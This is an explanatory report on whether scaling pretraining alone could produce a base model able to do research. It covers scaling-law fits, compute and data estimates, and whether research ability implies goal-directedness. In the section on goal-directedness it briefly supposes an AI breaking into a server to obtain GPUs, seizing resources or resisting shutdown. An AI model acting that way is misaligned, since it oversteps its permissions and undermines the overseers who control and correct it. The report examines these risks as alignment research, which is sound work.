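# Whether scaling alone can produce a base model able to do research, and whether research ability requires goal-directed thinking

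## The question, where it came from and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. People disagree about how far this method can go, including whether a network trained only to predict text could become able to do original research if it were large enough and had enough text to learn from. A related question is whether a system with that ability would also have to be good at pursuing goals in general. People who work on AI safety care about this because some of them hoped to use text predictors as research assistants with no aims of their own.

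### The basic terms

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky (2023) used an imaginary researcher, Alice, to think about these questions. Alice examines the neurons in neural networks to learn how the networks work. Suppose her notes are somewhere on the internet and contain the line "When I finish one neuron, I start on another."

A language model reads that line as a series of *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a long one. At each point, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

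*Pretraining* adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text and code so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The error at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "another" and the model gave it a 50% probability, the error is about 0.69; at 5%, it is about 3.0. Pretraining's only objective is to lower the average error over all tokens, which is called the *log-perplexity* or cross-entropy loss.

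Pretraining produces a *base model*. Given the first half of Alice's notes, it continues them in her style. Given only a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text. *Post-training* is all the training developers do after pretraining, for instance to turn the base model into a helpful assistant. One kind is *reinforcement learning* (RL), which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. A developer could reward the model each time its explanation of a neuron passes a test, and the model might then produce explanations that Alice would never have written.

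A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For example, a model studying a neural network might write that one neuron responds to dates and another to years, so the two may work together. The model reads each token it has written before producing the next, so it can build on its own intermediate steps. A *scaffold* is a program that prompts the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a search engine or a computer for running experiments, and passes its outputs back to it, all without changing the model's parameters.

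### How the question arose

In late 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute read drafts of a series on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and told him that he had left out a key difficulty. They debated this on Slack, and Karnofsky wrote up the exchange with Soares checking the text. To make their disagreement concrete, they imagined training a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with about 1,000 times as many parameters and with data and computing power to match. They assumed that at some point in pretraining this model would gain the raw ability to fill in for the best researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), well enough to solve the alignment problem mostly on its own. It would then get a very small amount of reinforcement learning (RL), about ten training episodes,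 to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would.

Soares and Karnofsky assumed the research ability for this thought experiment. Neither argued that pretraining on such a scale would produce it, and Karnofsky said that learning to do important alignment research from next-token prediction alone felt rather unrealistic. They disagreed about what would follow if it happened. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do this kind of research would be dangerous by default, because he thought the AI would learn to do it by developing general habits of pursuing goals, such as gaining resources and removing obstacles. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods.

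Jeremy Gillen discussed the premise around September 2024 in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. He retracted a view he had once presented in public to people new to alignment, that RL is what makes a language model potentially dangerous. On that view, a model without RL merely simulates the people who wrote its training text, so developers could build superhuman helpers out of language models with a little extra training and remain fairly safe. Gillen still thought this was roughly right about the models of the day, but he now thought he had been wrong to assume it would stay right for future models able to do research. He argued that a system that overcomes new obstacles has to choose its actions for their expected outcomes, however much or little RL was used to train it.

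One reader objected that superhuman models aren't needed for this. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had recently published the AI Scientist, a scaffold that takes a language model through the whole workflow of a machine-learning paper, and the reader suggested that improved versions might safely produce a great deal of human-level safety research. Another commenter found the AI Scientist's output unimpressive and thought this was to be expected, because a scaffold helps a model produce its better work more reliably but cannot supply insight that the model lacks. If that is correct, better research requires a better underlying model, and the question is how to produce one.

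In a footnote, the commenter was "uncertain-leaning-yes" on whether more parameters and more data would be enough to get a sufficiently smart base model. The commenter added that such a model would also need to be capable of goal-directed thinking, because good research seems to draw on the same capabilities as general goal-direction. Both statements are opinions from an informal thread, and the commenter offered no measurements for either. But they are specific enough to check against evidence, and they bring together what Karnofsky and Soares had divided into an assumption and an argument.

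These claims are hard to check partly because the people involved meant somewhat different things by "research". Karnofsky and Soares had in mind a system with many novel insights that could challenge existing paradigms, and they contrasted it with Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Gillen began with superhuman capability, then said that his argument also held for human-level generality. The footnote's author meant research from scratch: coming up with hypotheses worth testing, choosing among them, designing a good experiment and working out what its results mean. In this report, *research cognition* means these abilities plus a readiness to change course. The defender of the AI Scientist answered that almost no research is done from scratch and that nearly all of it combines or improves on existing ideas. A model that was competent at combining ideas but very poor at the rest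 would therefore be "able to do research" by some of these definitions and not by others.

### Two senses of goal-directedness

"Goal-directed" has a similar problem. In a reply to Gillen's retraction, the commenter mattmacdermott separated two meanings of the word, which the two then discussed further in a dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*. A system may have a *fixed goal*, which it works towards capably in every context. Or it may have what can be called *goal-directed ability*, meaning that it can work capably towards goals, but which goal it pursues, if any, depends on the context.

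Their main example is a six-month machine-learning project. Both agreed that a system able to complete one the way a human does would need some goal-directedness. It would have to identify an objective, break it into smaller ones, plan towards them, test its ideas, and revise its ideas, plans and objectives as it goes. Suppose the project runs short of GPUs, the chips used to run the experiments, and the system can break into a server that has some. A system that pursued the project's completion by any means would consider the break-in as an option. mattmacdermott thought a system could instead choose one experiment over another for the sake of the results, yet have no reason to break into the server even though it could.

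The distinction between goal-directed ability and a fixed goal matters because much of the worry about research-capable AI is about systems with a fixed goal. mattmacdermott thought that high capability implies goal-directed ability but not a fixed goal, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. If he is right, proving that research requires goal-directed ability would still leave open whether a system good at research will seize resources or resist being switched off. Gillen accepted most of the distinction but thought that goals which vary with context are unstable and tend to merge into a fixed one, both in training and in use. They therefore agreed that research requires goal-directed ability, at least for long projects, but disagreed about whether it also leads to a fixed goal.

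The distinction also affects how to interpret a test. A model that plans well for a goal someone gave it has shown goal-directed ability. To show a fixed goal, it would have to pursue the same end in settings where nobody had asked for it, or where the instructions called for something else. The footnote on LessWrong concerns only ability, since it says the model would need to be *capable of* goal-directed thinking.

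Ability is also the more natural of the two readings for base models, because the prompt largely determines whose behaviour a base model continues. A good enough predictor has to track what Alice is trying to find out when it is given her notes, and a rival's aim of proving her wrong when it is given the rival's notes. Nothing in the prediction task obviously favours either aim, though this does not settle what internal machinery the network develops.

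### The chain from scale to goal pursuit

The claims form a chain in which scale lowers prediction error, lower prediction error leads to reasoning, reasoning develops into the ability to do research, and that ability comes with the pursuit of goals.

In Karnofsky's sketch, a model early in training improves its predictions of Alice by learning shallow regularities, such as that her favourite colour is blue or that she examines one neuron after another. Once it has learned these, some of its remaining error is in passages where she has finished all the neurons in a network and has to think about how they fit together. If no shallow pattern helps there, the model can predict her next step only by working out something like what she would work out. The chain depends on this hoped-for step from prediction to reasoning, which could fail if ordinary training text contains too few such passages,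 or if the network finds a simpler pattern that predicts them almost as well.

A model's reasoning could improve a great deal without making it able to do research. The model might solve any well-posed problem that Alice gave it, yet go back and decode the first neuron again when she has decoded the last one and no instruction covers what comes next. A model that did get past that point might have learned planning that works for interpreting neural networks and little else. In that case, it could do research without pursuing goals more generally.

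Scale alone yields a researcher only if every step up to research holds. If, for illustration, each of those three steps had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all three hold would be about 51%. The step from research to goal pursuit is not part of this calculation. If pretraining falls short and developers reach research ability through some other kind of training, the question remains whether the resulting system must be goal-directed, and Gillen's argument would apply unchanged.

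### What "scaling alone" rules out

Scaling alone means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute, while still training the model to predict the next token. "AI built on scaled models" is a much looser description that also allows reinforcement learning, scaffolds, search tools and machine-made training problems whose answers a program can check. It still applies if a large base model is necessary for research but nowhere near sufficient.

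The LessWrong thread has an example of how easily the two claims can be confused. The defender of the AI Scientist expected many parts of machine-learning research to become automatable within three years, and counted on bigger base models, better scaffolds and checkable training data in mathematics and programming. A comment in Gillen's thread then cited o1 as significant evidence that models could soon become superhuman in those two subjects. OpenAI had used RL to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Its results make the three-year forecast more credible, but they give little support to the footnote's "leaning yes", because nobody can tell from o1's scores alone how much of the skill the base model had before RL.

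It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model. A base model that rambles when someone asks it for a research plan may be able to write a good one, since it has learned to continue documents of every quality and nothing in particular makes it continue this one well. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called *elicitation*, and the usual methods are careful prompting, drawing many samples and light training. Karnofsky's ten episodes of RL were elicitation, because he and Soares meant them to direct an ability that pretraining had already produced. After the success of o1 and its successor o3, a reviewer commented under the write-up that they did not see why so little RL should be enough.

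There is no agreed number of episodes after which training counts as adding an ability rather than eliciting one. Chain of thought raises a milder version of the same problem, because a model can do more when it writes out its reasoning than when it has to answer at once, even though its parameters are the same. In the footnote, written reasoning counts as part of what the base model itself produces, because practically every scaffold relies on it. By that definition, a research result would count in favour of scaling alone if a base model reached it by writing out its own reasoning, but not if the model reached it only after extensive RL.

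## How parameters and data lower prediction error, and how much more of each there is

Researchers have measured the link from scale to prediction error more than any other link in the chain. They train many small models, record the error of each, and fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, that predicts error from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and guesses about base models far larger than any that exist usually start from them too.

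### Prediction error in numbers

Suppose a model is reading Alice's notes and gives the next three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 5%. Its errors on them are 0.11, 0.69 and 3.00. The average, 1.26, is the model's log-perplexity, or loss for short, on this scrap of text. For a text of T tokens the definition is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

Raising e to the power L gives the *perplexity*, here about 3.5. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 3.5 equally likely tokens.

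The token at 5% accounts for almost four fifths of the total error in this example, so a model can lower its loss a lot by improving on a few hard tokens, though slight improvements on many easy ones can have the same effect. The loss also depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, which makes figures from different laboratories hard to compare.

### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final errors with this formula:

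L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the floor, the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because some of what people write is unpredictable from what came before. Nobody could know from Alice's notes alone whether she will write "start on another" or "move to the next one". Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning its real unpredictability, but nobody has measured it directly, and its value comes from fitting the formula.

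The term A/N^α is the extra error from using a finite network, which falls short of the perfect predictor even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra error from training on a finite amount of text. Halving the parameter term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so L is about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and L falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the larger model needs 100 times the compute.

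Increasing only one of the two would lower the error less. Ten times the parameters on the same text gives an error of 1.89, and ten times the text with the same parameters gives 1.86. Even an infinitely large network would stay at about 1.85 if it were trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens. Under an earlier scaling law, the best use of ten times the compute was 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as DeepMind's older Gopher. Gopher was four times as large but had been trained on about a quarter as much text, and Chinchilla beat it on nearly every task.

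Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its prediction error unless one also knows how much text it was trained on.

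The constants turned out to be unreliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. The published constants were wrong partly because they were rounded too heavily and partly because the fitting program stopped too early, which a lead author of the DeepMind paper confirmed. The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

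The re-fit still supports increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, but it gives a higher estimate of the lowest prediction error any model could reach. The 2022 constants predict an error of 1.81 for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, which is slightly below the re-fit's minimum.

### What a drop of 0.12 can mean

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers prediction error from 1.94 to 1.81. That is only about 6% of the total error, but it is half of the error above the 2022 floor, which is the only part any predictor could remove. The larger model gives each correct token a probability about 13% higher on average. These gains multiply, so the probability of a whole 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of about 10⁵³.

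The average also doesn't show where the improvement happened. If the whole drop fell on one token in twenty, the model's probability for each of those tokens would rise almost twelvefold, for example from 5% to 58%. Those tokens could be where Alice works out how her neurons fit together, or they could just as well be dates, surnames and boilerplate that a larger network has more room to memorise. The scaling law can't be used to distinguish these cases, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to the overall prediction error.

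A small drop in loss can accompany a visible gain in test scores. For Gopher's size and data, the 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%). These two results may be noise, since a single subject has far fewer questions than the whole test, but they are a reason not to assume that a lower loss means better reasoning across the board.

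### The Karnofsky–Soares model in numbers

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a hypothetical model with about 1,000 times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or about 175 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 3.5 quadrillion training tokens and, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about 4×10³⁰ FLOP. GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the larger model would use about 12,000 times as many tokens and about 12 million times as much compute.

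The table gives the loss of this model and three smaller ones under three sets of constants. The last set comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula to C4, a collection of web text, with both exponents set equal at 0.353. Because C4 is different text, the losses in that column can't be compared with those in the other columns, but the drops in loss between models can.

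| Parameters and tokens | Compute (FLOP) | 2022 constants | 2024 re-fit | Fit to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 6×10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 | 2.02 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 6×10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| 10 trillion, 216 trillion | 1.3×10²⁸ | 1.75 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| 175 trillion, 3.5 quadrillion | 4×10³⁰ | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Floor (E) | no finite amount | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.87 |

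All three fits put the imagined model within 0.03 of its floor, but a model can be close to the floor on average and still far from it on the tokens that matter for research. With the 2022 constants, the remaining gap is 0.024. If all of it came from one token in 200, the model's probability for each of those tokens would still be more than a hundred times too low, and the decisive steps of original research are probably rarer than that in ordinary text. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic, Patel added in his own voice that a model at the floor would be smart enough to automate most cognitive labour. That may be right, but it may not apply to a model that is only close to the floor on average.

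Patel's Skeptic put the compute for an AI "reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper" at 10³⁵ FLOP, about 27,000 times the Karnofsky–Soares figure. Patel called the underlying curves handwavy, and according to a footnote, the estimate is for manuscript-length text that nobody could distinguish from a human's, a test that a useful paper need not pass. The two figures still show how little one can infer from the scaling law alone about where research ability begins, because converting a loss into an ability takes a separate assumption.

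### Extrapolating far beyond the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. The Karnofsky–Soares model has 11,000 times that many parameters and 7,000 times that much text. Its training compute is at least 75 million times that of any run in the fit.

Signs of trouble appeared much closer to the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation of compute in three ways, which gave 1.5, 1.7 and 4.1 trillion tokens for a model of 67 billion parameters, and 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion for one of 10 trillion parameters. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains the widening gap. Under the formula, the best number of tokens per parameter grows with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With the 2022 constants, that exponent is about 0.1,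 so the ratio keeps rising as budgets grow. In the re-fit, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the line of best results bends slightly as models grow, but left the bend out of their projections.

More careful fitting does not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. They compared the fits' predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of 14 on one set and 146 on another. Part of this spread arose because standard software had not found the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within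 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. These comparisons also extrapolate by a factor of only 300, far less than 75 million.

The shape of the formula may also be wrong. It adds a term for parameters to a term for data, which implies that extra text helps a small network as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated how the two interact in a grid of training runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding E. On their own grid at Meta, the Chinchilla formula mispredicted the loss of larger held-out runs by 5.2% on average and the new formula by 0.7%, though those runs had only about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. An error of 5% on a loss of 1.9 is about 0.1, nearly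 as large as the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. On a second grid, however, the new formula was hardly better, with an error of 2.3% when extrapolating far beyond the grid, compared with 2.5% for the Chinchilla formula.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions. I would trust the law that more parameters and more text lower the loss, with diminishing returns, and I would use it for rough planning one or two orders of magnitude ahead. The last rows of the table are illustrations.

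### How large base models are in 2026

Few developers state the size of their best models, and the figures that circulate for the flagships of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are rumours. Microsoft AI (2026), however, reported in a technical report of June 2026 that its post-trained model MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. The model is a *mixture of experts*, a network in which each token passes through only some of the parts. Its base model, MAI-Base-1, learned from 30 trillion tokens, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a reader's notes on the technical report. With 35 billion active parameters, that training would take about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, ten times Chinchilla's compute.

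In October 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that Microsoft had finished pretraining a larger successor, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days. The model reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. The article gives neither a token count nor a total in FLOP. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round number assumed here, the run would have used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the second row of the table, so a model has probably already been trained with about a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

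Chinchilla uses every parameter on every token, so it is unclear whether its formula should take MAI-Base-2's active or total parameter count. The parameter term would be 0.08 with the 80 billion active parameters and 0.02 with the 2.8 trillion total parameters, and the right value is presumably somewhere between. The Karnofsky–Soares model, an enlarged GPT-3, has about 60 times MAI-Base-2's total parameters and 2,200 times its active ones, and needs about 70,000 times the compute assumed for MAI-Base-2.

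*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year. Four more years at that pace would turn 5×10²⁵ FLOP into about 1.3×10²⁸ by 2030, the third row of the table, and training would reach the Karnofsky–Soares budget around 2034. MAI-Base-2 may well not be the largest run of 2026, but starting from a run ten times larger would bring that date forward by less than two years, still after 2030. The main doubt is whether fourfold growth can last, since it requires spending more, building better chips or both, every year.

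### How much text there is

The outlook for text is worse. The same estimates cited by Kim and colleagues have the amount of web text growing by only 3% a year. The imagined model needs 3.5 quadrillion tokens, more than 100 times the 30 trillion that MAI-Base-1 learned from. If those 30 trillion tokens were all the usable text, it would take about 160 years at that growth rate to reach 3.5 quadrillion. If there were ten times as much usable text, it would still take more than 80 years.

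The stock of training text is hard to estimate because it depends so much on what counts as usable. Patel's Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024 and thought that his paper-writing model would need 100,000 times more data than existed. At 20 tokens per parameter, that implies a stock of about 6 trillion tokens, and Microsoft has since trained on five times as many. The Skeptic was wrong about the date and underestimated the stock. His claim that a couple of twofold improvements in efficiency would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude is better supported.

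A developer could also train the 175-trillion-parameter network on the 30 trillion tokens of text available. The 2022 constants give a loss of 1.76, only 0.05 above the figure for the full amount of text, so the shortage would hardly matter if the formula held at one token for every six parameters. The formula has done worst at such low ratios. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because DeepMind's data contained losses in that range up to 70% higher than for runs with similar compute. Nobody knows why those losses were so high. The errors Videau and colleagues found in the Chinchilla formula were also largest where parameters and text were most out of balance.

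### Ways round a shortage of text

The simplest remedy is to use the same text more than once. Developers have long done this on a small scale. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, though on less than a quarter of the available news and code. To test how far repetition can go, Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and assumed unlimited compute. With standard settings, a network of 300 million parameters at first improved with repetition, then began to memorise its training set and got worse at predicting text it had not seen. Larger networks didn't solve this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

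They then increased *weight decay*, a setting that pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best value for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay and the number of repetitions adjusted for each network size, the loss fell steadily as networks grew, following the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions. On this curve, an infinitely large network would still have a loss of 3.43, because it would have only 200 million tokens to learn from.

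Kim and colleagues did better with an *ensemble*. They trained several networks independently on the same text and averaged their scores for each possible next token. Three networks of 300 million parameters each had a lower error than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large network. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the error predicted for ensembles as the size and number of their networks grow without limit. A single small network trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

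These are large improvements for such simple changes, and Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that they persist with more text. But the models tested were tiny. Even if the full factor of 5.17 held at the scale of the thought experiment, the 175-trillion-parameter model would need about 680 trillion tokens instead of 3.5 quadrillion, still more than 20 times what MAI-Base-1 used. Saving data this way also requires more compute, and there is already too little for the Karnofsky–Soares model.

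Training on repeated text counts as scaling alone, because the network still learns only to predict the next token and the developer adds only compute. Higher weight decay also counts, although it improves the method rather than increasing the size. Ensembles are a borderline case. Each member is an ordinary base model and the average is still a prediction of the next token, but someone who says that a large enough network will learn to do research usually means a single network. I would count ensembles, because nothing in the procedure rewards the model for reasoning or for reaching a goal.

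Another possibility is *retrieval*, in which the model looks up related passages in a database as it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues note that one such system effectively increased the number of training tokens about tenfold. But retrieval is closer to giving the model a search tool, so if a model with retrieval could do research, that would not show that scaling alone was enough.

Images, audio and video offer far more raw data than text, and a developer can cut them into tokens without changing the training objective. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between size and data in other media but did not test it. The law's data term counts text, so someone would have to measure how many tokens of video replace one token of text when the task is to predict Alice's notes. Footage of laboratory work might replace text well, but most video probably would not. Other media are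 not literally "more text", but the model still learns from them by predicting recordings of the world.

Text written by models is the hardest case to classify. Patel's Believer thought that models could write their own training material because they judge reasoning better than they produce it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Patel he guessed that data would not be a blocker. The Skeptic found no public evidence that training on such material worked at scale. Whether it counts as scaling alone depends on where the new information comes from. A base model trained on its own unfiltered output would on average learn nothing, because it already makes the predictions it would be practising. If a program checks the output and keeps the correct proofs, the checker supplies the information, and the method starts to resemble reinforcement learning. If the text comes from a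 reasoning model that has already been through reinforcement learning, the new base model can pick up reasoning habits that it might not have learned from any amount of human text.

This makes the label "base model" less informative than it used to be, because two networks with the same objective and the same loss can get their reasoning from different sources. According to the same reader's notes, Microsoft kept model-generated text out of MAI-Base-1's pretraining data. Any reasoning it showed before post-training would therefore be better evidence for scaling alone than the same performance from a model trained on an undisclosed mix of human and machine-written text.

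## What base models have gained as their prediction error fell

A scaling law predicts how well a larger base model will guess the next token, but not what else the model will be able to do. Learning that requires comparing the measured errors of real models with their abilities, and the largest developers have usually kept those errors secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published some of its models' errors in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from lower log-perplexity. He also wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on log-perplexity, that nobody crosses until methods for understanding and monitoring AI have improved.

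### OpenAI's series

The test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI keeps it out of the training data so a model can't do well by memorizing it.

Pachocki calls a base model a *compressor*, because a program can use the model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. The higher the probability the model gave a token, the fewer bits that token takes. A thousand tokens of the test code would take about 1,310 bits at GPT-4's log-perplexity of about 0.91, and about 1,100 bits at 0.76. These log-perplexities are not comparable with the losses of around 1.9 in the scaling-law fits, which come from different text.

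| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Base model | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | not named | new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | not named | "groundbreaking results" on open mathematics problems |
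| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | none yet | further abilities, which he does not try to name |

The series begins with GPT-3.5 because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on a different kind of text, and Pachocki considers their error on code a poor guide to their general ability. He still sees them as part of the same trend. GPT-2 reached record-low perplexity on older test sets and could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

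The table gives prediction errors for base models, but most of the abilities it lists come from models that had further training. ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 after further training, and the systems that work on open mathematics problems have almost certainly had a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL). Pachocki treats the abilities as *latent* in the base model, so that post-training only elicits them. If he is right, base models already have the abilities in the table. But if RL adds new abilities, the last column, like o1's scores, mixes what pretraining and RL contributed.

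### Three years at nearly the same error

The series resembles an experiment, though OpenAI did not plan it as one. Base-model error barely changed for nearly three years while post-training changed a great deal, and then the error dropped.

In an analysis for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had published, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Most of the slower decline came at the start. At 0.022 a year, the error would fall by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, but it had already fallen by that much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The blogger thezvi (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure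 of Intelligence*) likewise saw little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Some outside observers suspect that several models in this period, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, share one base model, based on how accurately they answer questions about events from different years. That would explain part of the flat line, since OpenAI would have been post-training the same network repeatedly.

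Finished systems became much more capable in those years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Developers then used RL to train *reasoning models*. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, o1 142.7 in December, o3 147.1 the following April and GPT-5 150.0 in August 2025. Scores thus rose by more than 13 points in eleven months, while models without this training improved by about 6 points a year.

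Progress was still fast at the end of the flat stretch. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. On the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 31.0% to 40.3% between the same two models.

nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread dating from 2024, noticed that the trend in OpenAI's best index scores became about twice as steep in the second half of 2024. Anthropic's trend steepened by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that both companies had got the same boost from large-scale RL at different times. OpenAI's half of this fits the loss series well, because its scores sped up while its base models were hardly improving. Anthropic has published no comparable losses, so its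 half remains a guess.

A system can therefore become much better at reasoning without a better base model, but this doesn't mean that scaling alone would have failed. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI released no base model in those years with a much lower error than GPT-4, so there was little opportunity to see what one could do. Pachocki's reading could also still be right, since GPT-4's base model may already have contained abilities that developers needed two or three years to bring out. If so, low error was not enough to make those abilities usable, and anyone who judged the base model by its ordinary answers would have badly underestimated it.

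### GPT-4.5 and the supposed wall

In the autumn of 2024, headlines began saying that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published a year later, looks back on the dispute. Companies were reportedly gaining too little from larger pretraining runs to keep making them bigger. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

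GPT-5 seemed to confirm the headlines. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern with GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

Transformer's sources gave a less dramatic explanation, that developers had run short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models. GPT-4 reportedly took around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips 90 to 100 days to train. Using a hundred times as much computing would take about 800,000 of the newer H100s, each about three times as powerful, running for months. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, many of which it needed to serve users and run experiments. RL was also giving larger gains for less money. On this account the scaling of pretraining had paused, and Epoch AI's researchers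 expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining than GPT-4.5 had.

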